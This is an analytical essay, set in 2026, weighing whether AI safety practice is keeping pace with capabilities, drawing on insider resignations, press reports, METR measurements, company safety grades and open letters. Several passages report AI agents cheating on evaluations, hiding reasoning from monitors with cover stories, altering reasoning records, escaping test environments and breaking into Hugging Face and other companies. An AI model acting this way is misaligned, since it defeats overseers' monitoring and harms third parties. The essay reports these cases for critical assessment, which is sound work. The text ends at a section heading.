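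The attendees did not agree that the community should do more about AI systems seizing power. On average they leaned slightly towards giving that danger fewer resources, although those who expected powerful AI by 2032 leaned towards more. They gave much more support to work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example by establishing a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 wanted to increase that work. The agenda and some widely read memos had emphasised this danger, and some attendees answered after reading them.

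The organisers report broad agreement in their summary of the memos that present safety frameworks and evaluations are necessary but insufficient. This supports the claim that safeguards are inadequate, but the organisers did not count how many attendees agreed. Attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models, while others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned.

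The organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already believed these risks deserve dedicated work. Earlier interviews with safety specialists had the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges that everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI threatens humanity's existence.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control or understand. He wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

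This claim is about what a whole group of people believe, and one person can't establish that, even one who has worked at two of the leading companies. The word "could" also makes the claim imprecise, since an engineer who put the chance of extinction at 1% might agree with it, and so might one who put it at 50%.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues did believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Coxon had spoken of the end of this decade, about six years before Hubinger's period ends. Some reports did not clearly distinguish the two timeframes. In the L.A. Times article, for example, the phrase "this decade" appears in the summary at the top.

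Later in September, Hubinger said more directly that safety is not keeping pace. Quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he wrote, "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). This is better evidence of whether he thinks safety is keeping pace than an estimate of extinction. A person could think that safety was keeping pace and still see a 10% chance of disaster, because even the best available safeguards might fail.

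Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who favours a slowdown, also supported Coxon and saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

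Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that several people whose jobs involved AI safety had resigned or gone public with serious concerns in February, before Coxon left with a warning. Days before Coxon's warning, OpenAI leaders including Sam Altman had also said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's complaint, as Chivers put it in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), was that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of the race. Executives might describe those stakes in public and still run their companies as if the stakes were lower.

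### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

The anonymous sources described two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Second, the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Pachocki, a named source, had also reported in his September essay that this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable.

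In the article's main quotation, a researcher predicts that if developers make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The sources claim that internal models were already difficult or impossible to contain in tests. This claim is more relevant to whether current safeguards are adequate, because it concerns existing models.

Some of the people Mills spoke to thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Multiple employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

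In Field's earlier interviews, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Their reasons were mainly commercial. Participants mentioned protecting a competitive advantage in 12 interviews, saving scarce computing power in 10, and preventing the technology from spreading in 6. A company might therefore keep a model private even if its staff don't think it is unsafe.

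Axios's "many employees" could be a small minority. At a company with 2,000 researchers and engineers, for example, 5% would be 100 people, about four times as many as Mills's sources, some of whom worked outside the two companies. The article is good evidence that serious doubts exist at both companies, but it doesn't show how many employees share them.

Other news outlets made the report sound broader. IBTimes UK's headline, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, described a group that included outsiders as "AI staffers". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* and Business Standard covered the same report. These articles repeat one reporter's findings, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

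It is also unclear when opinion inside the companies changed. The commentator Andrew Curran said attitudes began to shift in June among the laboratory staff he knew, according to IBTimes UK. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the July break-in at Hugging Face started a broader change in thinking. Both could be right about different people, but nobody surveyed staff before and after.

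### Who speaks publicly, and why

The staff who speak publicly are probably more worried than the average employee. Many are safety researchers, whose job is to look for ways that models can go wrong. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to resign publicly or talk to journalists. Each such resignation leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, even though outsiders hear more alarm.

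Some worried employees probably stay silent to protect their careers or finances. Even July's letter from laboratory staff, which many prominent people signed, had 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of public warnings could therefore overstate or understate concern inside the companies.

Staff who want their employers to change also have a reason to express their concerns forcefully, though this doesn't make the concerns insincere. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that internal objections have influenced companies, partly because executives fear losing people they need.

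Some critics see the warnings as marketing for powerful products. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* notes that both companies kept warning of danger while releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Some also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who have raised this possibility about calls for closer scrutiny of models that anyone can download. Amodei himself has accused rival executives of "commercial and political positioning" in what they say about keeping humans in control.

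These motives could explain some statements by executives, but they don't explain Coxon's resignation well. He criticised both companies and accused them of playing down how powerful their systems might become, which is the opposite of hype. The sources in the Axios report are also unlikely to be part of a sales campaign. Business customers want to hear that a model is powerful, but not that the company that made it can't control it or that the company's executives may put profit before safety.

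Share prices don't clearly show that alarm raises a company's value. Anthropic's shares first fell below their initial price in early trading on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall. Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, Tom's Hardware reports. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

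People who dismiss the warnings can have commercial motives too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the fears a distraction, and his company earns more when laboratories train more models. A speaker's motives are a reason to look for other evidence, but they aren't enough to tell whether a warning or a reassurance is true.

### Whether insiders' probability estimates deserve extra weight

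Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, academics who are sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, argue that people who estimate the probability of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their guesses better than anyone else's. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this argument in response to Hubinger's 10% estimate.

Weather forecasts and estimates of the risk of dying in a plane crash are based on many past cases, Shendruk explains, but AI has never caused human extinction. There is also no agreed method for calculating the risk that it will. Averaging many estimates doesn't solve the problem if none of them has a sound basis. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 169 experts in AI and forecasting, and in nearly every group the estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%. Experts with reliable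 evidence about the probability should have agreed more closely.

Laboratory staff may have special knowledge because they work with systems that outsiders can't examine. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees can also see how their companies make decisions, including whether managers delay a launch after a bad test result and whether a safety team has enough time to finish its work.

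Both sides have a point, because an estimate of extinction combines questions that insiders can help answer with others that they can't. It can be written as a product of three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(developers build dangerously capable AI) × P(they lose control of it, if they build it) × P(everyone dies, if they lose control)

Laboratory staff have useful evidence about the first probability and some about the second. Working at an AI company gives people little special insight into the third, which depends on matters such as biology, military security and how governments respond. Optimists argue, for instance, that even a very capable AI system would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would give people a chance to stop it.

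Suppose an employee puts the first probability at 80% and the second at 50%. The risk of extinction is 0.4% if the third is 1%, and 20% if the third is 50%. If the employee then sees a new model evade its monitors and raises the second probability to 75%, the range becomes 0.6% to 30%. The inside information raises the estimate by half, but the estimate still varies by a factor of 50 depending on what the employee thinks would happen after a loss of control.

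Hubinger's figure of more than 10% therefore deserves little extra weight as a measurement just because he works at Anthropic. Insiders' reports about safeguards deserve much more, especially when they describe a specific event. An employee can report that a model hid its reasoning in a test without estimating the chance of extinction, and an independent tester with access to the model could check the claim.

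## Checking the belief against indicators of safety practice

The available indicators are better evidence that safeguards are inadequate than that they are falling further behind. In July 2026, an outside panel gave no leading AI company better than a C+ for safety, and that same month OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. But the share of papers on safety at the main machine-learning conferences has risen steeply since 2019, and outside evaluators have been working inside at least one frontier laboratory.

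Whether safety is keeping pace also depends on what "keeping pace" means. It could mean that safety research grows as fast as capabilities research, that developers have each protection working before they use the capability it is meant for, or that serious harm becomes no more likely as systems improve. These standards can give different answers. Suppose engineers improve a filter so that it lets through 0.1% of attempts to misuse a model instead of 1%. If attempts rise from 1,000 a month to 20,000 over the same period, successful misuse still doubles, from 10 cases a month to 20.

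### How fast AI is becoming more capable

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Its original method assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

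log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

When success and failure are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is e^(a/b). A four-hour horizon means the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people four hours, not that it can do any job unsupervised for that long.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since been faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which means eightfold growth in a year. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But one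 plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a published 10-hour horizon might be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". Replacing that set is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In November, METR published tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

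Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. The score was higher than the recent trend predicted, though they note that it is only one data point. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train models on them, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

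METR, whose researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, has also estimated how fast the company's models are improving. It found that they had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. If the main estimate is right, Anthropic now has about one year to do safety work that it could previously have spread over two.

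Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

Progress on benchmarks may overstate progress in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. So the tasks the agents complete half the time would probably take a person only a few hours. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data show much slower growth between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Even so, the success rate doubled in seven months, and safety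 measures would have had to improve quickly to match that.

### Grades for the companies

The most detailed comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute gathered public documents, benchmark results and companies' answers to a questionnaire, covering 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

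| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

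Among the eight companies in both editions, four grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. Some of these changes may be small. In the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- 2.7, and the institute seems to round down. OpenAI therefore missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04.

A lower grade also doesn't necessarily mean a company's practices got worse. The panel used absolute standards, but a reviewer who thinks more powerful models need stronger protection might mark down a company that had changed nothing. That would be a reasonable way to judge whether safety is keeping pace. But individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how many reviewers thought this way.

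The panel had reasons to be strict. Its members include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who says the race to build more capable AI has become more extreme, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute itself launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in early 2026, according to its news page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The low grades are therefore weaker evidence than the differences between companies' grades, since the same panel graded all nine.

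Even those differences partly reflect how much companies disclose. The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral also objected that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores combine technical work with governance and transparency, so they do not show how safely any particular model performs.

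Regardless of how strictly the panel graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their systems came close to dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this suggests that the voluntary system began eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A pledge to pause commits a company to having protections ready before it goes further, so weakening it is direct evidence of slipping standards.

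Broader reviews also describe a gap. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* says that evaluation methods and governance frameworks are struggling to keep pace with the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February with the involvement of several governments, but it states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, its chair or any individual contributor. It also predates the summer's break-ins. A more recent official judgement came in November, when the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister and called the limitations of current safety techniques significant.

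### Safety's share of research

Researchers publish far more on AI safety than they used to. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. An AI model classified each paper as safety or non-safety from its title and abstract, with fairness, truthfulness and general reliability treated as separate topics. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

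Even this growth supports two opposite conclusions. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, while other papers, judging by the percentages, rose from about 3,000 to about 11,000. Safety research therefore grew more than a hundredfold and the rest less than fourfold, so by growth rate safety is catching up quickly. But the gap widened, because annual output rose by about 1,000 papers in safety and about 8,000 in the rest of the field.

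Older figures can't be compared with the conferences' 8.3% to show whether safety's share of AI research has risen. A Georgetown University study found that about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 was about safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the result as a sign that there was more talk about safety than data. But Georgetown counted all AI research, not just papers at three conferences, and its definition of safety included ethics.

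Paper counts also don't measure whether the research protects anyone. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only nine are about control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The count covers only conference papers, so it leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

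The staff time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The company attributes the rise to new hires and researchers moving from other work, and says growth sped up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face break-in. This is some of the best evidence on the priority claim because it measures what a frontier laboratory did with its staff. But OpenAI produced the figure itself, and a 77% increase could mean going from 100 workweeks to 177 or from 1,000 to 1,770.

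### What the incidents and pauses show

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation, and it later emerged that they had breached a second company too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. In late September, OpenAI reported another escape and paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino, 2026, in *'We can't trust them completely'*). Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

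OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how well the public safeguards work when they are on. They do show that the barriers around the tests were too weak for models running without other protection, and that both companies misjudged the danger.

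OpenAI's monitoring failed more clearly, because it did not flag what the agents were doing. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the agents had also tried to hide their actions by changing the records of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan said the AI tools that investigators used to review those records were "super, super unreliable". Chan also thought the safety evaluations that laboratories publish before a release might not represent how they use the model themselves. If so, a company could publish good test results while running the same model internally under more dangerous conditions.

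The number of incidents is a poor measure of whether safety is getting worse, because it depends on how many tests companies run and how much they disclose. A company that never looked for escapes could report none. If a company ran ten times as many tests as before and had three times as many escapes, each test would be 70% less likely to result in an escape.

A pause over a safety problem can be a sign that safeguards are working, because someone has to notice the problem, report it to someone with the authority to stop the work, and persuade that person to accept the delay. But a pause after an escape also means that earlier protections failed. OpenAI's second pause suggests that its fixes after the first were incomplete, or that its newer models found different weaknesses.

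Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of working safeguards, since the company acted on internal tests before releasing the model. The same is true of Anthropic's six-week delay in November if, as the company said, it used the time to strengthen safety. None of this affected the Future of Life Institute's grades, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

### Evidence that safety measures are improving

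Even the index's strict panel found some progress. Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models. Anthropic had committed to third-party audits in its framework, and Meta was offering rewards for finding flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

Laws may have helped, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The panel still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

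Outside evaluation has also gone further than it had a year earlier. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and that the company said it would give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers much like what employees have.

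But METR has this access only because Anthropic allows it, and the redactions in its November report show how much the company can hold back. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the much stricter independence standards for bank examiners. Requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Until binding rules apply, a company could withdraw an evaluator's access when it expects bad results, which is when outside scrutiny would matter most.

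AI might also speed up safety research. Good evidence shows that it helps with parts of AI research in general. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, though only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The evidence on safety research is less encouraging. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a common kind of safety work, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

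This weakness could widen the gap between capabilities and safety. Some safety work has answers that a computer can check, but deciding whether a test would catch a deceptive model takes judgement. If AI speeds up coding more than it speeds up that kind of judgement, capabilities research will gain more from automation than safety research will.

Improvements at the leading companies also do little to reduce the risk from less careful companies' models. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, could break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its developer, Z.ai, got a D- in the index. A better filter at Anthropic wouldn't stop a criminal from using GLM 5.3, so even rapid progress at the companies with the best grades might leave the public no safer.

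### Why capability and safety have no common unit

The pace of AI capability and the pace of AI safety can't be compared the way two cars' speeds can, because they have no common unit like kilometres per hour.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one point on a benchmark might be a trivial improvement in one place and a huge one in another. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better. But they can't reliably show how much better it is, so they can't show how fast AI is improving.

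METR's time horizon has the same problem, although hours look like equal units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the horizon by ten.

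Whether OpenAI's safety work seems to have kept pace with capability depends on how capability is measured. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, an increase of 100%. Staff time on safety rose by 77% over a similar period, so safety seems to have fallen behind. But the same improvement reduced the agents' failure rate from 77% to 54%, a drop of only 30%, and by that measure safety seems to have grown much faster than capability. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether OpenAI's models became safer, because staff time measures effort, not results.

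A shared measure of capability would solve part of the problem. In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure is better. Pachocki hopes developers can use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

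thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but raises two objections. Perplexity measures only pretraining, so it misses everything a model gains from later training. It also depends on how a developer divides text into pieces and which text it uses for the test, which makes companies hard to compare. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A safety standard that relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

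Developers could partly avoid the need for a common unit for safety and capability by linking specific capabilities to specific protections. For example, once a model can break into well-defended computer systems, a rule might require its developer to show, before using it internally, that independent testers had tried and failed to make it escape. An auditor could then check whether the developer had complied. But somebody would still have to decide how many testers were enough, how long they should try and what risk of escape to accept. People who disagreed about that risk could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether safety had kept pace.

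## Practitioners' calls for international coordination

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development across the whole field. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no commitments by signing. Public statements like theirs show that many practitioners fear safety will fall behind and think companies or countries must act together to prevent it, though such statements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

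### Statements and proposals since 2023

| Text | Request | Signatories or author | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Researchers and public figures, including Elon Musk | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None |
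| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 people | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | None |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Evaluators inside companies, limits agreed among democracies, then global coordination | Dario Amodei | Anthropic admits evaluators |
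| Pachocki's post, November 2026 | Common limits on models until safety research reaches a milestone | Jakub Pachocki | No limit or date |

Leaders of AI companies were more willing to sign the extinction statement, which called for no restrictions, than the pause letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell backed the pause letter, but Musk was the only AI company leader who did. Two months later, the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement.

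Amodei signed the extinction statement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what developers would have done with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

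The 2025 superintelligence statement drew by far the most signatures of the three later texts that people could sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. But signatories did not have to work in AI. The statement also gave no criteria for "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in", so people could support it whether they expected scientists to agree within five years or never.

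### What the laboratory employees signed

The open letter Pacing the Frontier warns of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. The full text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi.

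This combines a version of the safeguards claim about future systems with a request to prepare for a slowdown, rather than a demand for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Their published comments differ widely. Vie McCoy of OpenAI is "not in favor of stopping" and wants to be sure that any slowdown ends. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Their colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. He also worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development".

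Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording was too soft. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while some signatories meant human extinction. Zvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to keep it because it let more people sign. But the ambiguity makes it harder to tell from a signature what the signatory fears.

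### What the number of signatures shows

On the day of the launch, Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes, estimated the share of employees at each company who had signed by dividing the number of signatories by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% for Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219), or about 4% overall.

These shares are rough. Some of the "Google" signatories work outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, but 10,219 is far fewer than Google's whole workforce. The list akrolsmir copied also includes a recruiter and a salesperson, so not every "AI company employee" builds AI. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate, since the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all on the list.

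Trask's figures are better read as minimums. Everyone who signed presumably supported the request, but many supporters may never have seen it, or may avoid petitions. If one in three supporters at Anthropic signed, support there would be about 29%. If only one in ten did, nearly everyone there would support it. Nobody knows which is closer. The gap between companies is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's staff may be more worried than Google's, or the organisers may have reached a larger share of them.

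Employees may also have felt some pressure to sign. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of the two companies who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, which takes less courage than publicly disagreeing. But nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some evidently expected signing to harm them.

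More people signed after the launch, and Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The later signatories may have agreed all along, so the increase doesn't show that opinion shifted.

It is harder to find out why people signed than to count how many did. An engineer may sign because she fears losing control of AI, wants her employer to look responsible, or wants rules that would hold back a rival. A company's lobbying can help outsiders judge its sincerity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has criticised OpenAI for working against proposals in Massachusetts and other states that would make outside audits compulsory. That is evidence about OpenAI's management, but it doesn't show why the 350 employees signed.

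### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay is stronger evidence of what a company will do, because it included a commitment. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

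He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

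Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk endorsed the essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a company's own testing.

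Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who is at Anthropic by invitation can report a problem but can't punish anyone for it. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market debut.

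Amodei has since moved towards Karpf's position on enforcement. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

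In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that legislators could require risk reports in a way that an unwilling company could not game. If evaluators can't see enough to judge whether a company is keeping a promise, a larger agreement that relies on them will also be weak.

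### Pachocki's common limits

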